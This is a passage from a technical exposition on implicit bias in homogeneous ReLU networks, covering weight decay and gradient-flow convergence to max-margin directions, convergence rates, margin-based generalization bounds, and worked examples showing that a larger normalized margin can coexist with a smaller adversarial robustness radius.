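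For homogeneous networks with the exponential loss, the limit follows from a short argument based on one by Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*. Let θ be a global minimizer of the loss plus weight decay, with norm ρ and normalized margin γ_λ. All vectors of norm ρ have the same penalty, so θ has the lowest loss among them. With N examples, any summed loss lies between e^(−q_min) and N·e^(−q_min). The loss at θ is therefore at least e^(−γ_λρ^L), and the best direction, with normalized margin γ, has a loss of at most N·e^(−γρ^L) at the same norm. Since θ does at least as well,

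γ − γ_λ ≤ (ln N)/ρ^L.

As λ goes to 0, the minimizer's loss must go to 0 as well, which forces ρ to infinity. The right-hand side then vanishes.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already proved the result for the logistic loss, with any positive power of any norm as the penalty, and extended it to multiclass classification. An approximate minimizer also has nearly the largest margin. The theorem holds for networks of any depth and width, as long as the output is homogeneous and continuous in the parameters.

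The inequality also shows when λ is small enough. For 50,000 training examples, ln N is 10.8, so the bound barely constrains the direction until γρ^L, the largest margin attainable at that norm, is well above 11. In the one-example calculation with γ = 0.5, a weight decay of 0.0001 gives an output margin of only 9.2, so networks trained with ordinary weight decay may be far from the limit the theorem describes.

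Several directions can also tie for the largest margin. Ties are normal in neural networks, because swapping two hidden neurons changes the direction of the weights but not the function. Directions that give different functions can also tie. Nacson and colleagues show that, as the norm grows, the minimizers of the loss approach the tied directions that also maximize the second-smallest margin among the training examples, then the third-smallest, and so on.

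A larger obstacle is that the theorem assumes a global minimizer. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds one in two-layer networks of infinite width, and they leave finite networks for future work. They also trained a two-layer network on 200 synthetic examples, with λ = 0.0005 and with no penalty, and averaged the results over 20 trials. The penalty improved both the normalized margin and the test accuracy. However, they started from large weights, and without a penalty the neurons' on–off patterns hardly changed during training, so the penalty had a lot of room to help.

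Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) ran a more realistic test in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay and saw no visible improvement in the margins. They normalized by a different quantity, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary weight decay brings a network close to its largest margin.

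Even the exact limit may not be the best classifier. Rosset and colleagues doubted that max-margin solutions predict better than solutions with a well-chosen positive λ, but left the question open.

### Why generalization bounds divide by the margin

The scaling problem also shapes the theory that connects small weights with good performance on new data. The theorem by Bartlett and colleagues bounds the test error, with high probability, by the share of training examples whose output margin is at most γ, plus a term that grows with

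‖X‖R/(γn).

Here γ is any positive threshold, n is the number of training examples, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the examples' squared lengths. R is the spectral complexity, the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor that compares two norms of each weight matrix.

Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free network with L layers by 10 multiplies R and all the output margins by 10^L. The share of examples with margins below 10^L·γ is then the same as the share that was below γ before, so the bound doesn't change, as it shouldn't, because the test error stays the same.

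A generalization bound needs both the margin and the weight norms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a bound that contains the margin but no weight norms. Multiplying the last layer by a million would divide the complexity term by a million, so the bound would guarantee almost no test error for any network that fits its training data. This would hold even for networks trained on random labels, which can't do better than chance on new examples. A bound that contained the weight norms but not the margin could be made just as small by shrinking the weights.

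The division also helps with real networks. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing this product by the margins removed the growth. The raw output margins looked similar whether the labels were real or random, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels.

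Wei and colleagues combine such a bound with their theorem on weight decay. In the limit of vanishing λ, the test error of the global minimizer is at most of the order of

C/(γ·L^((L−1)/2)·√n)

plus smaller terms, where C is the largest input length and γ the largest normalized margin that the architecture can attain. The number of neurons doesn't appear. Adding neurons can't lower γ, since the new ones can have zero weights, so the bound never gets worse as the network gets wider. This would fit the early experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which the test error kept falling as they added neurons, although they had used no penalty.

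How much the bounds explain is less certain. Vardi notes that nobody knows whether they are tight enough for training sets of realistic size. The review *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports that changing some training settings moves margin-based bounds in the opposite direction to the actual error. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) set the normalized margin directly and found settings in which it had no effect on generalization. In standard training, however, a larger normalized margin tended to improve generalization in networks that could generalize at all.

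### Multiplying the weights by ten

Any claim about norms in a homogeneous network can be tested by multiplying all the weights by 10 and checking whether the claim still holds. The claim that small weights explain robustness fails this test. A second test is to multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10. The table applies both tests to a bias-free ReLU network of order L.

| Quantity | All weights × 10 | One layer × 10, the next ÷ 10 |
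|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | × 10 | generally changes |
| Smallest output margin | × 10^L | unchanged |
| Lipschitz constant | × 10^L | unchanged |
| Normalized margin | unchanged | generally changes |
| Margin divided by the product of layer norms | unchanged | unchanged |
| Robustness radius | unchanged | unchanged |

A quantity can pass both tests without measuring robustness. For example, a large normalized margin can occur with a small radius. But a quantity that fails the first test can't explain robustness on its own. The claim that training prefers small-norm solutions fails this test as worded, but passes if it means that training prefers directions in which a small norm is enough to give every training example a margin of 1.

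The same fix works for measured norms. Before comparing two trained networks of the same architecture, one can rescale each so that its smallest output margin on a shared training set is 1. The norm of each network is then γ^(−1/L), where γ is its normalized margin. In the two-neuron network, this changes the misleadingly small norm of (0.05, 0.05, −0.1, 0.1) from 0.158 to 1.58. That is larger than the norm of 1 at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), where the smallest radius is larger than at (0.05, 0.05, −0.1, 0.1).

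## Training: the norm grows without bound while the direction settles

Weight decay that shrinks to zero leads to the largest normalized margin if training finds a global minimizer. A related guarantee for gradient flow without a penalty doesn't require a global minimizer, but it is less specific about where training ends. Lyu and Li proved most of the gradient flow guarantee in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky completed the proof in 2020.

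### The directional convergence theorem

The theorem applies to networks that are positively homogeneous of some order L in their parameters and are trained with a loss that has an exponential tail, such as the exponential, logistic or cross-entropy loss. The network must also reach a time t₀ at which it classifies every training example correctly and has a low enough loss. With two classes, a summed loss below 1 for the exponential loss or ln 2 for the logistic loss is enough, because a single misclassified example would contribute at least that much. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it stays below this threshold after t₀.

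Under these assumptions, as t goes to infinity,

ℒ(θ(t)) → 0, ‖θ(t)‖ → ∞ and θ(t)/‖θ(t)‖ → θ̄,

where θ̄ is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem. A KKT point θ gives every training example an output margin qₙ of at least 1 and satisfies

θ = μ₁∇q₁(θ) + … + μ_N∇q_N(θ).

The multipliers μₙ can't be negative, and they are zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1.

Training doesn't always reach the time t₀. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 16 hidden ReLU neurons to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data. The other seven ended with every hidden neuron inactive, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

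For gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size, Lyu and Li proved a version that requires small enough steps and a network that is smooth in its parameters, which excludes ReLU networks. With a smooth loss, they could prove a lower bound on how much each step reduces the loss, but they knew of no such bound for a function with kinks.

### Stretching and turning

The proof splits the velocity dθ/dt into a radial part, which points along θ, and a tangential part, which is perpendicular to it. With the exponential loss summed over the examples, the velocity is e^(−q₁)∇q₁ + … + e^(−q_N)∇q_N. Taking the product with θ and applying Euler's theorem to each term gives

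½ d‖θ‖²/dt = L(e^(−q₁)q₁ + … + e^(−q_N)q_N).

Once all the margins are positive, so is the right-hand side, and the norm keeps growing. The radial part only lengthens θ, so any change in robustness comes from the tangential part.

To follow the turning, Lyu and Li use a smoothed version of the normalized margin,

γ̃(θ) = ln(1/ℒ(θ))/‖θ‖^L.

The smoothed margin γ̃(θ) is at most the normalized margin γ(θ) and at least γ(θ) − (ln N)/‖θ‖^L, so the two converge as the norm grows. Among vectors of equal norm, the one with the lower loss has the larger γ̃. The tangential part of the velocity lowers the loss as fast as possible at a fixed norm, so it raises γ̃, and stretching θ never lowers γ̃. After t₀, the smoothed margin therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the direction changes. The normalized margin can still fall briefly.

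Lyu and Li also bound how much turning can occur. Write θ̂ for θ/‖θ‖ and measure progress by s = ln‖θ‖ instead of time. Their key inequality is then

d ln γ̃/ds ≥ L‖dθ̂/ds‖².

Since γ̃ can't exceed the largest normalized margin, the squared turning rate has a finite total over training. There must then be arbitrarily late moments when the direction hardly turns. At such a moment the velocity is almost parallel to θ, so θ nearly satisfies the KKT equation with each μₙ proportional to e^(−qₙ). Examples with larger margins have exponentially smaller multipliers, which vanish in the limit. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that this last step holds for any optimizer if the loss vanishes and the gradients align with the parameters.

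The direction may never settle, even if the square of its turning rate has a finite total over time. For example, if the turning rate is 1/s, its square has a finite total, but the direction turns through about ln s radians, which grows without limit. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. For networks, they could therefore prove only that any direction to which θ̂ keeps returning is a KKT direction.

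Ji and Telgarsky proved that the path of θ̂ has finite length, which rules out endless circling. Their proof requires the network to be "definable", a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy it. They also trained a homogeneous version of AlexNet on the CIFAR images and found that the normalized margins of the individual examples levelled off. They plotted these margins against the logarithm of the inverse loss rather than the number of steps, so the plot doesn't show how many steps convergence takes.

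### How slowly the norm grows

The growth rate is easy to derive for a network of order 1 with one training example and a fixed direction. If the normalized margin is γ, the output margin is q = γ‖θ‖, and gradient flow gives dq/dt = γ²e^(−q). The solution is e^q = γ²t + constant, so q and the norm both grow like ln t.

For a network of order L, Lyu and Li prove that, up to constant factors, the norm grows as

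(ln t)^(1/L)

and the loss falls as 1/(t(ln t)^(2−2/L)). The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues agree with this. Their loss fell roughly as 1/t when the output weights were fixed, which makes the order 1, and as 1/(t ln t) when training adjusted both layers, which makes it 2.

In a deep network, the norm can grow without bound but so slowly that the growth is almost unnoticeable. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, ln t doubles, so by the formula the norm doubles at order L = 1 but grows by only 19% at L = 4 and 5% at L = 14. The output margins grow like ‖θ‖^L, so they roughly double in all three cases.

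### From the limit to a finite training time

The norm of the parameters grows without bound during training, so there is no final parameter vector whose robustness we could calculate. But robustness depends only on the direction θ̂(t), which converges to a limit θ̄, so we can study the decision boundary of the network at θ̄.

A statement about θ̄ doesn't automatically apply to a network trained for a finite time. For any fixed input x, the output f(θ̂(t); x) converges to f(θ̄; x). If the limit is 0.3, for example, the output eventually stays above 0.2, so the network predicts +1 from then on. If the limit is 0, the output can approach it from either side, so the limit doesn't determine the predicted class.

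One perturbation is enough to show that a network isn't robust. If f(θ̄; x + δ) is nonzero and has the wrong sign, then the trained network also misclassifies x + δ from some finite time on.

Proving robustness is harder because the limiting output must be nonzero and have the correct sign for every perturbation of size ε or less. If it does, the limiting margin has a positive minimum over these perturbations, and the outputs converge uniformly over them, so after some finite time none of them can fool the trained network. The trained network's radius therefore eventually exceeds any number below the limiting radius. It can stay well above the limiting radius if the limiting output reaches zero but never changes sign.

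*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) studies a small network in which such zeros occur. The network has two hidden neurons without biases, and training adjusts both layers. The training examples are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. Suppose one neuron starts active on both examples, with a positive output weight, and the other starts inactive on both. The inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so its weights never change. The active neuron's weights grow without limit, and its incoming weights turn towards (0, 1). When all the weights are divided by the growing norm, the inactive neuron's weights shrink to zero, so the limiting network outputs 0 wherever the second coordinate is negative.

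The trained network behaves differently there. Suppose the idle neuron's incoming weights are (0, −1). At the input (0, −1), it is eventually the only active neuron, so the network's output equals that neuron's output weight. If that weight started at −1, moving either training example straight down by slightly more than 1/4 eventually makes the output negative. If it started at +1, no input ever has a negative output. Both networks converge to the same direction, so the limiting output of zero doesn't distinguish them.

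### Why the limit can miss the largest margin

A KKT point need not have the largest normalized margin, and the same network is an example. Its weights converge in direction to a KKT point where the active neuron has incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, and the idle neuron's weights are all zero. Both margins are 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1, and the squared norm is 8. If each neuron instead handles one example, with incoming weights parallel to that example, a squared norm of about 3.88 is enough to keep both margins at 1. The normalized margin is then 1/3.88, about 0.26, compared with 1/8 = 0.125 at the KKT point.

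Here the better solution is also more robust. If an output of zero counts as an error, both examples have a radius of 0.25 at the KKT point. With one neuron per example, the nearest input with zero output is the origin, and the radius is 1.03.

Vardi and colleagues prove that the KKT point isn't even a local optimum. Tilting the active neuron towards one example, even by an arbitrarily small amount, and using the idle neuron to make up the output lost on the other lowers the norm. The first-order conditions don't detect this improvement because the idle neuron's contribution is a product of incoming and outgoing weights that are both zero, so small changes to them have no first-order effect on the output.

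The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the second coordinate of both examples were 0.01 instead of 1/4, the KKT point would have 50 times the smallest possible squared norm, and its radius would be 0.01, compared with about 1 for the smallest-norm solution.

Vardi and colleagues state that this failure occurs with constant probability when the starting weights are random. With Gaussian weights and these two examples, the probability is about 0.6%. This probability falls quickly with width, because a wide network is likely to contain neurons that start active on just one example. Vardi and colleagues also construct a ReLU network with four hidden neurons, all nonzero in the limit, that converges to a KKT point that is not a local optimum, so excluding idle neurons doesn't solve the problem in general.

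In fully connected networks without activation functions, the limit direction provably has the largest normalized margin. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, it is provably at least a local optimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. With three or more layers, it can fail to be even a local optimum.

### Convergence at a rate of 1/ln t

In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, with training points −1 and +1, the limit direction is as robust as possible. They checked every combination of activation patterns and found only one KKT direction, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), at which the smallest radius is 1.

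They then proved that gradient descent with a step size of up to 0.5 also converges to this direction from almost all starting points where the average exponential loss is below 0.5, but very slowly. The shortfall (1 minus the smallest radius) shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

The cause is an imbalance in the starting weights that training never removes. Eventually each neuron is active on only one training point. From then on, every step adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, and adds to b₂ what it subtracts from w₂, so w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay constant. Smorodinsky and colleagues show that b₂ − b₁ converges to half the sum of these two constants, which is usually nonzero. In the boundary x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), the numerator therefore approaches a constant while the denominator grows like ln t. As the weights grow, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t.

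Their non-asymptotic result concerns a particular range of starting weights, with w₁ between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0, and both biases zero. For a step size η of at most 0.3 and t ≥ 7/η steps,

x*(t) ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)).

At η = 0.1 and a million steps, this is 1/(25 + 5 × 12.9), or about 0.011, so the radius is at most 0.989.

The true shortfall in this range is about nine times larger. The table below uses gradient flow to approximate gradient descent, starting from w₁ = 2.85 and w₂ = −0.25.

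| Steps at η = 0.1 | Boundary x* | Smallest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10¹² | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With zero biases, the boundary starts in the best possible position, but training first moves it away. The initial output is 2.85 at the point +1 but only −0.25 at −1, so almost all of the gradient comes from −1. As a result, b₂ grows much faster than b₁ and moves the boundary towards +1. The boundary then returns so slowly that reducing the shortfall to 0.01 would take more than 10⁵⁶ steps.

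These starting conditions are rare, although Smorodinsky and colleagues say standard initialization commonly satisfies them. Under He initialization, which here draws both weights from a normal distribution with variance 2 and sets the biases to zero, a start falls in this range about 0.15% of the time.

Their simulation of 10,000 gradient descent runs, from He initialization with a step size of 0.05, gives a better picture of typical runs. Only the 2,368 runs in which w₁ started positive and w₂ negative fitted the two training points. In all of these, b₂ − b₁ settled close to its predicted limit, mostly within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of them, the limit was at least 1 in absolute value, so a shortfall of 0.01 would require w₁ − w₂ to reach about 100.

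In a median run, however, |b₂ − b₁| settles at only about 0.38, so with a step size of 0.1, the shortfall after a million steps is about 0.03.

### How much the slow rate matters

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this convergence "prohibitively slow". It is too slow for near-perfect robustness in this network, since even the median run would need roughly 10¹⁷ steps to bring the shortfall down to 0.01. But that run already has 97% of the best possible radius after a million steps, so the slow rate reduces the radius only slightly in a typical run.

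Nguyen and colleagues trained a different two-neuron ReLU network, which converges at a similar rate. Its training points were −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1, so the best boundaries are at −1/2 and +1/2. Their formula for the trained network implies that after t steps at a constant step size η, each boundary is still about ln 3/(4 ln(ηt)) too close to the middle point. At η = 0.1 and a million steps, the gap is about 0.025, or 5% of the best radius. Here the main term of the gap doesn't depend on the starting weights, so changing them wouldn't remove it.

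Larger networks may be much further from their limiting directions. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that convergence is unlikely to be faster in larger networks, but they tested only the two-neuron network. Lyu and Li trained their digit network for 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, and its normalized margin reached only about 0.00018 and was still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. The constant-rate run had therefore reached at most about 15% of the largest possible normalized margin, long after it had fitted its training data. Raising the learning rate carries a risk for ReLU networks, though. Smorodinsky and colleagues note that one oversized step can switch a neuron off permanently.

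Slow convergence matters less for ordinary test accuracy. Vardi describes a result by Shamir for linear predictors, which have the same logarithmic rate. They generalize well long before the direction is close to its limit, because they already have a large enough margin on enough of the training examples. That doesn't help the least robust examples, which determine the smallest radius.

Stopping early can also leave a network with a different bias from the one the theorem describes. Vardi gives the example of certain networks without activation functions, in which each hidden neuron is connected to only one input coordinate. Training these networks forever favours predictors that rely on few input coordinates. Stopping at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, favours predictors with a small Euclidean norm instead if the starting weights were large relative to that loss. A proof about the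 limiting direction therefore applies to an actual network only if training has continued long enough to bring it close to that limit, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes.

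## Why a large normalized margin need not mean a large robustness radius

Even if training reached the direction with the largest normalized margin, the network might not be robust. The normalized margin depends only on the outputs at the training examples, while the robustness radius depends on how the output changes as an input moves away from them.

### From parameter space to input space

For a linear classifier without a bias, the normalized margin equals the smallest robustness radius on the training set, so the weight direction that maximizes the margin also maximizes this radius.

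A bias is enough to make the normalized margin differ from the robustness radius. For the earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and a bias of −5, the input (2, 1) has an output of 5 and a radius of 1. But the parameter vector (3, 4, −5) has length √50, so the normalized margin on this example is 5/√50, about 0.71. The bias increases the parameter norm without making the output steeper. This effect matters much more in a network with many neurons than in a linear classifier.

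For homogeneous networks in general, Lyu and Li use a lower bound. Let β be the Lipschitz constant of the network after its parameters have been divided by their norm. For a correctly classified example (x, y),

r(θ; x, y) ≥ y·f(θ/‖θ‖; x)/β.

This bound is the earlier certificate, margin divided by Lipschitz constant, with both parts divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li use it to argue that longer training should improve robustness on the training set because it raises the normalized margin. But a change in direction that raises the margin can also raise β, so the bound need not rise. Even if the bound does rise, the radius may fall, as long as it stays above the bound.

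Lyu and Li cite a theorem in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) that gives four lower bounds on the robustness radius, each of which divides the output margin by an upper limit on the network's slope. The tightest bound uses the steepest slope within the radius around the example, so computing it requires already knowing the radius. The others use the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the product of their Frobenius norms (a matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Sokolić and colleagues point out that training usually optimizes the separation between classes at the network's output, and that a large separation there doesn't necessarily mean a large distance in the input space.

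### Longer training on handwritten digits

Lyu and Li tested the argument on their four-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST). They raised the learning rate as the loss fell and measured robustness at five points during training. Each normalized margin below is the smallest output margin divided by the product of the layer norms, which is their version for layered networks.

| Model | Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
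|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 2 | 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 3 | 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 4 | 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

All five models classify the whole training set correctly. Lyu and Li estimated the radii with the Carlini–Wagner attack for Euclidean perturbations and plotted the share of images whose estimated radius exceeded ε.

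On the training images, robust accuracy increased from each model to the next for ε below about 0.3. For larger ε, it still increased from model 1 to model 4, but model 5's advantage over models 2 to 4 became small or disappeared at some values of ε. Model 5 always stayed clearly ahead of model 1. On the test images, the five curves were almost indistinguishable for ε below about 0.2. Above that, robust accuracy again increased from model 1 to model 4, and model 5 was clearly better than model 1.

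The improvement is probably real, although large outputs could in principle have produced a false one. A training loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² means the smallest output margin is around 2,000, which is large enough to disable an attack on the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this problem because it uses differences between logits. Lyu and Li also varied the attack's learning rate and other settings, and the curves kept their shapes and relative positions.

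It is harder to say that the larger normalized margin caused the improvement in robustness. Between models 4 and 5, the normalized margin grew by a factor of 2.6, but robust accuracy improved little. Lyu and Li suggest that the local Lipschitz constant may also have changed during training. They propose combining longer training with methods that constrain this constant.

Another possible reason would apply even to a linear classifier. The normalized margin depends only on the training example with the smallest margin, while robust accuracy counts all the examples. In the earlier linear example, weakening the weight decay raised the smallest radius but lowered the average. A similar trade-off would produce gains at small ε that fade at larger ε, as in the training-set curves. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

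The lower bound is also far too loose to account for the measurements. In a fully connected ReLU network with one output and no biases, the margin divided by the product of the layer norms is a lower bound on the radius. In a convolutional layer with 5 × 5 filters, each pixel can appear in up to 25 patches, so the layer can stretch distances by up to √25 = 5 times the norm of its weights. The second layer's 3 × 3 filters contribute a factor of 3, and having several classes contributes a factor of √2. For model 5, dividing by these factors gives a guaranteed radius of 1.18 × 10⁻³/(15√2), or about 0.00006. The measured differences between the models appear at perturbations thousands of times larger.

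Other experiments have found that robustness improves long after a network has fitted its training data. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) introduces the term "delayed robustness" for this and offers a different explanation. A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions, within which each neuron stays on or off and the output is a linear function of the input. Late in training, the boundaries between these regions move away from the training examples and towards the decision boundary, which leaves the network smoother around the examples.

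*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also reports delayed robustness under AutoAttack, in a digit classifier and two language models, one of them Pythia 160M. The language models aren't homogeneous, so a theorem about normalized margins can't explain their improvement. Something else that changes during long training may therefore have contributed to Lyu and Li's result too.

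### Two networks for orthogonal inputs

A network with a larger normalized margin can also have a much smaller robustness radius. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi and colleagues give a case simple enough to check by hand. The training set has d examples, where d is even. Example i has the value √d in coordinate i and 0 in all the others, so the examples are orthogonal and each has length √d. The first half have label +1 and the rest have label −1.

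Both networks have one hidden neuron per example, and the output weight of neuron j is the label yⱼ. For an input with coordinates x₁, …, x_d, the first network computes

f(x) = y₁σ(2x₁/√d − 1) + … + y_dσ(2x_d/√d − 1),

and the second has smaller incoming weights and no biases:

g(x) = y₁σ(x₁/√d) + … + y_dσ(x_d/√d).

At example i, neuron i of the first network receives 2 − 1 = 1 and every other neuron receives −1, so the output is yᵢ. In the second network, neuron i receives 1 and the others receive 0, so the output is again yᵢ. Both networks therefore have an output margin of exactly 1 on every example, and the one with the smaller norm has the larger normalized margin.

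When d = 100, each neuron of the biased network has an incoming weight of 0.2, a bias of −1 and an output weight of ±1. These contribute 0.04 + 1 + 1 = 2.04 to the squared norm, for a total of 204 across the 100 neurons. Each neuron of the bias-free network contributes 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, for a total of 101. Both networks have order 2, so their normalized margins are 1/204 ≈ 0.0049 and 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. The bias-free network is therefore better by the standard of the max-margin problem.

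Suppose an attacker perturbs an example with label +1, whose own coordinate is 10 and whose other coordinates are 0. In the biased network, the example's own neuron stays on until its coordinate falls to 5, and every other neuron stays off until its coordinate rises to 5. A perturbation shorter than 5 can do neither, so the output stays positive. If an output of zero counts as an error, the radius is 5. To make the output negative, the attacker has to lower the example's own coordinate by 5 and raise another by slightly more than 5, which takes a perturbation slightly longer than √50, or about 7.07.

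Vardi and colleagues attack the bias-free network by adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to examples with label −1. The corresponding neurons were exactly at their activation threshold, so each now outputs 0.4/10 = 0.04. Together they subtract 50 × 0.04 = 2 from the network's output, which falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 0.4 × √50 ≈ 2.83 and flips the network's prediction on all 50 examples with label +1. Adding 0.4 to each of the other 50 coordinates instead flips its prediction on the 50 examples with label −1.

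In the biased network, that perturbation raises the input of each opposing neuron from −1 to −0.92, so all of them stay off and the output is still 1.

A perturbation of length 2.83 takes the bias-free network's output to −1, but an attacker only needs to bring it to zero. Half of that perturbation is enough. If the attacker also lowers the example's own coordinate a little, the shortest successful perturbation has length √(2d/(d + 2)), which is 1.40 for d = 100.

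| d | Network | ‖θ‖² | Normalized margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | biased | 204 | 0.0049 | 5 |
| 100 | bias-free | 101 | 0.0099 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | biased | 20,004 | 0.000050 | 50 |
| 10,000 | bias-free | 10,001 | 0.00010 | 1.41 |

The gap grows with the dimension. At d = 10,000, Vardi and colleagues' perturbation still has length 2.83, which is only 2.8% of the input's length, while the biased network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

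Vardi and colleagues constructed both networks by hand and describe the comparison as just an example. It proves that a network with a larger normalized margin can have a smaller robustness radius, but it doesn't establish which network training would find. That requires a separate argument. They give one for nearly orthogonal training data, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) gives one for clustered data.

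### The lower bounds rank the networks wrongly too

Dividing the output margin by the Lipschitz constant does not correct the ranking. Both networks are steepest where all 100 neurons are on. There the biased network has a slope of 0.2 in every coordinate, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.2 × √100 = 2. The bias-free network has half that slope in every coordinate, so its constant is 1. With an output margin of 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 for the biased network and 1 for the bias-free network, even though the bias-free network is less robust.

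Applied to these networks at d = 100, the four bounds of Sokolić and colleagues give the following values.

| Output margin divided by | Biased network | Bias-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope within the radius | 5 | 1 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| True radius | 5 | 1.40 |

Only the first bound ranks the networks correctly, and it is exact for the biased network. Within distance 5 of a training example, only that example's neuron is on, so the slope is 0.2 and the bound is 1/0.2 = 5. The region where all 100 neurons are on is much farther away, but it determines the global Lipschitz constant. At d = 10,000, the global bound for the biased network is still 0.5, a hundred times smaller than the radius of 50.

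This supports Lyu and Li's suspicion that a local Lipschitz constant matters. It also means an experiment could track both the normalized margin and the global Lipschitz constant and still miss a large change in robustness.

### Halving the weights and balancing the layers

Comparing the two networks' norms was fair only because their output margins were equal. Halving every parameter of the biased network, including the biases, divides its squared norm by four, from 204 to 51, which is less than the bias-free network's 101. Its outputs on the training examples fall from ±1 to ±0.25. Each neuron still switches on at the same input, so its robustness radius stays at 5, compared with 1.40 for the bias-free network.

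Halving the weights therefore reverses the order of the raw norms, as rescaling did for the two-neuron network. The normalized margins don't change, since 0.25/51 equals 1/204. The less robust network still has the larger normalized margin, so the scale of the weights doesn't explain this failure.

Balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms widens the gap between the two networks' squared norms, so unequal layers don't explain the gap either. The biased network hardly changes, because the bias of −1 already gives each neuron an incoming norm of about 1.02 against an output weight of 1. Its balanced total is 200 × √1.04, still about 204. In the bias-free network the incoming norm is only 0.1, so balancing reduces each neuron's contribution from 1.01 to 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 and the total from 101 to 20. This raises the ratio between the squared norms from 2 to 10, or from 2 to 100 at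 d = 10,000.

Smaller norms are possible. Merging the 50 neurons with positive output weights into one, and the 50 with negative output weights into another, gives

σ((x₁ + … + x₅₀)/10) − σ((x₅₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/10).

This network also has an output margin of 1 on every example. Its squared norm is only 3, even without balancing, so its normalized margin is 1/3. Its radius is exactly 1. For an example with label +1, an attacker can reach the decision boundary at this distance by lowering each of the first 50 coordinates by 0.1 and raising each of the others by 0.1. Across the three networks, with the first two balanced, the normalized margin rises from 0.0049 to 0.05 to 0.33, while the radius falls from 5 to 1.40 to 1.

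### What the biases do

The negative biases keep each neuron off until its coordinate has risen by a certain amount, so a change spread thinly over many coordinates does not switch any neurons on. In the bias-free network, every training example lies exactly on the switching point of 99 neurons, so an attacker can activate every opposing neuron at once by spreading a small change over many coordinates.

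The biases also add to the parameter norm. At d = 100 they contribute 100 of the 204 in the squared norm of the biased network, and the incoming weights must double to keep the outputs at ±1. The biases don't increase the output margin on the training examples, where the other neurons output zero with or without them. The max-margin objective depends only on the norm and the training margins, so the biases make it worse despite the protection they provide.

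To see how large a bias the protection requires, give every neuron a bias of −s, for s between 0 and 1, and an incoming weight of (1 + s)/√d. The output margin on every example is then still 1. At s = 0 this is the bias-free network, and at s = 1 it is the biased one. An attacker who switches on k opposing neurons does best by changing k + 1 coordinates by equal amounts, and needs a perturbation of length

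√d(1 + ks)/((1 + s)√(k + 1)).

The radius is the smallest of these values for k from 0 to d/2. With s = 0, the length falls as k grows, so the best attack uses every opposing neuron. With s = 1, the length grows with k, so the best attack only switches off the example's own neuron. The table gives the results for d = 100.

| Bias | ‖θ‖² | ‖θ‖² after balancing | Opposing neurons in the best attack | Radius |
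|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 20 | 50 | 1.40 |
| −0.1 | 102 | 30 | 8 | 5.45 |
| −1/3 | 113 | 72 | 1 | 7.07 |
| −1 | 204 | 204 | 0 | 5 |

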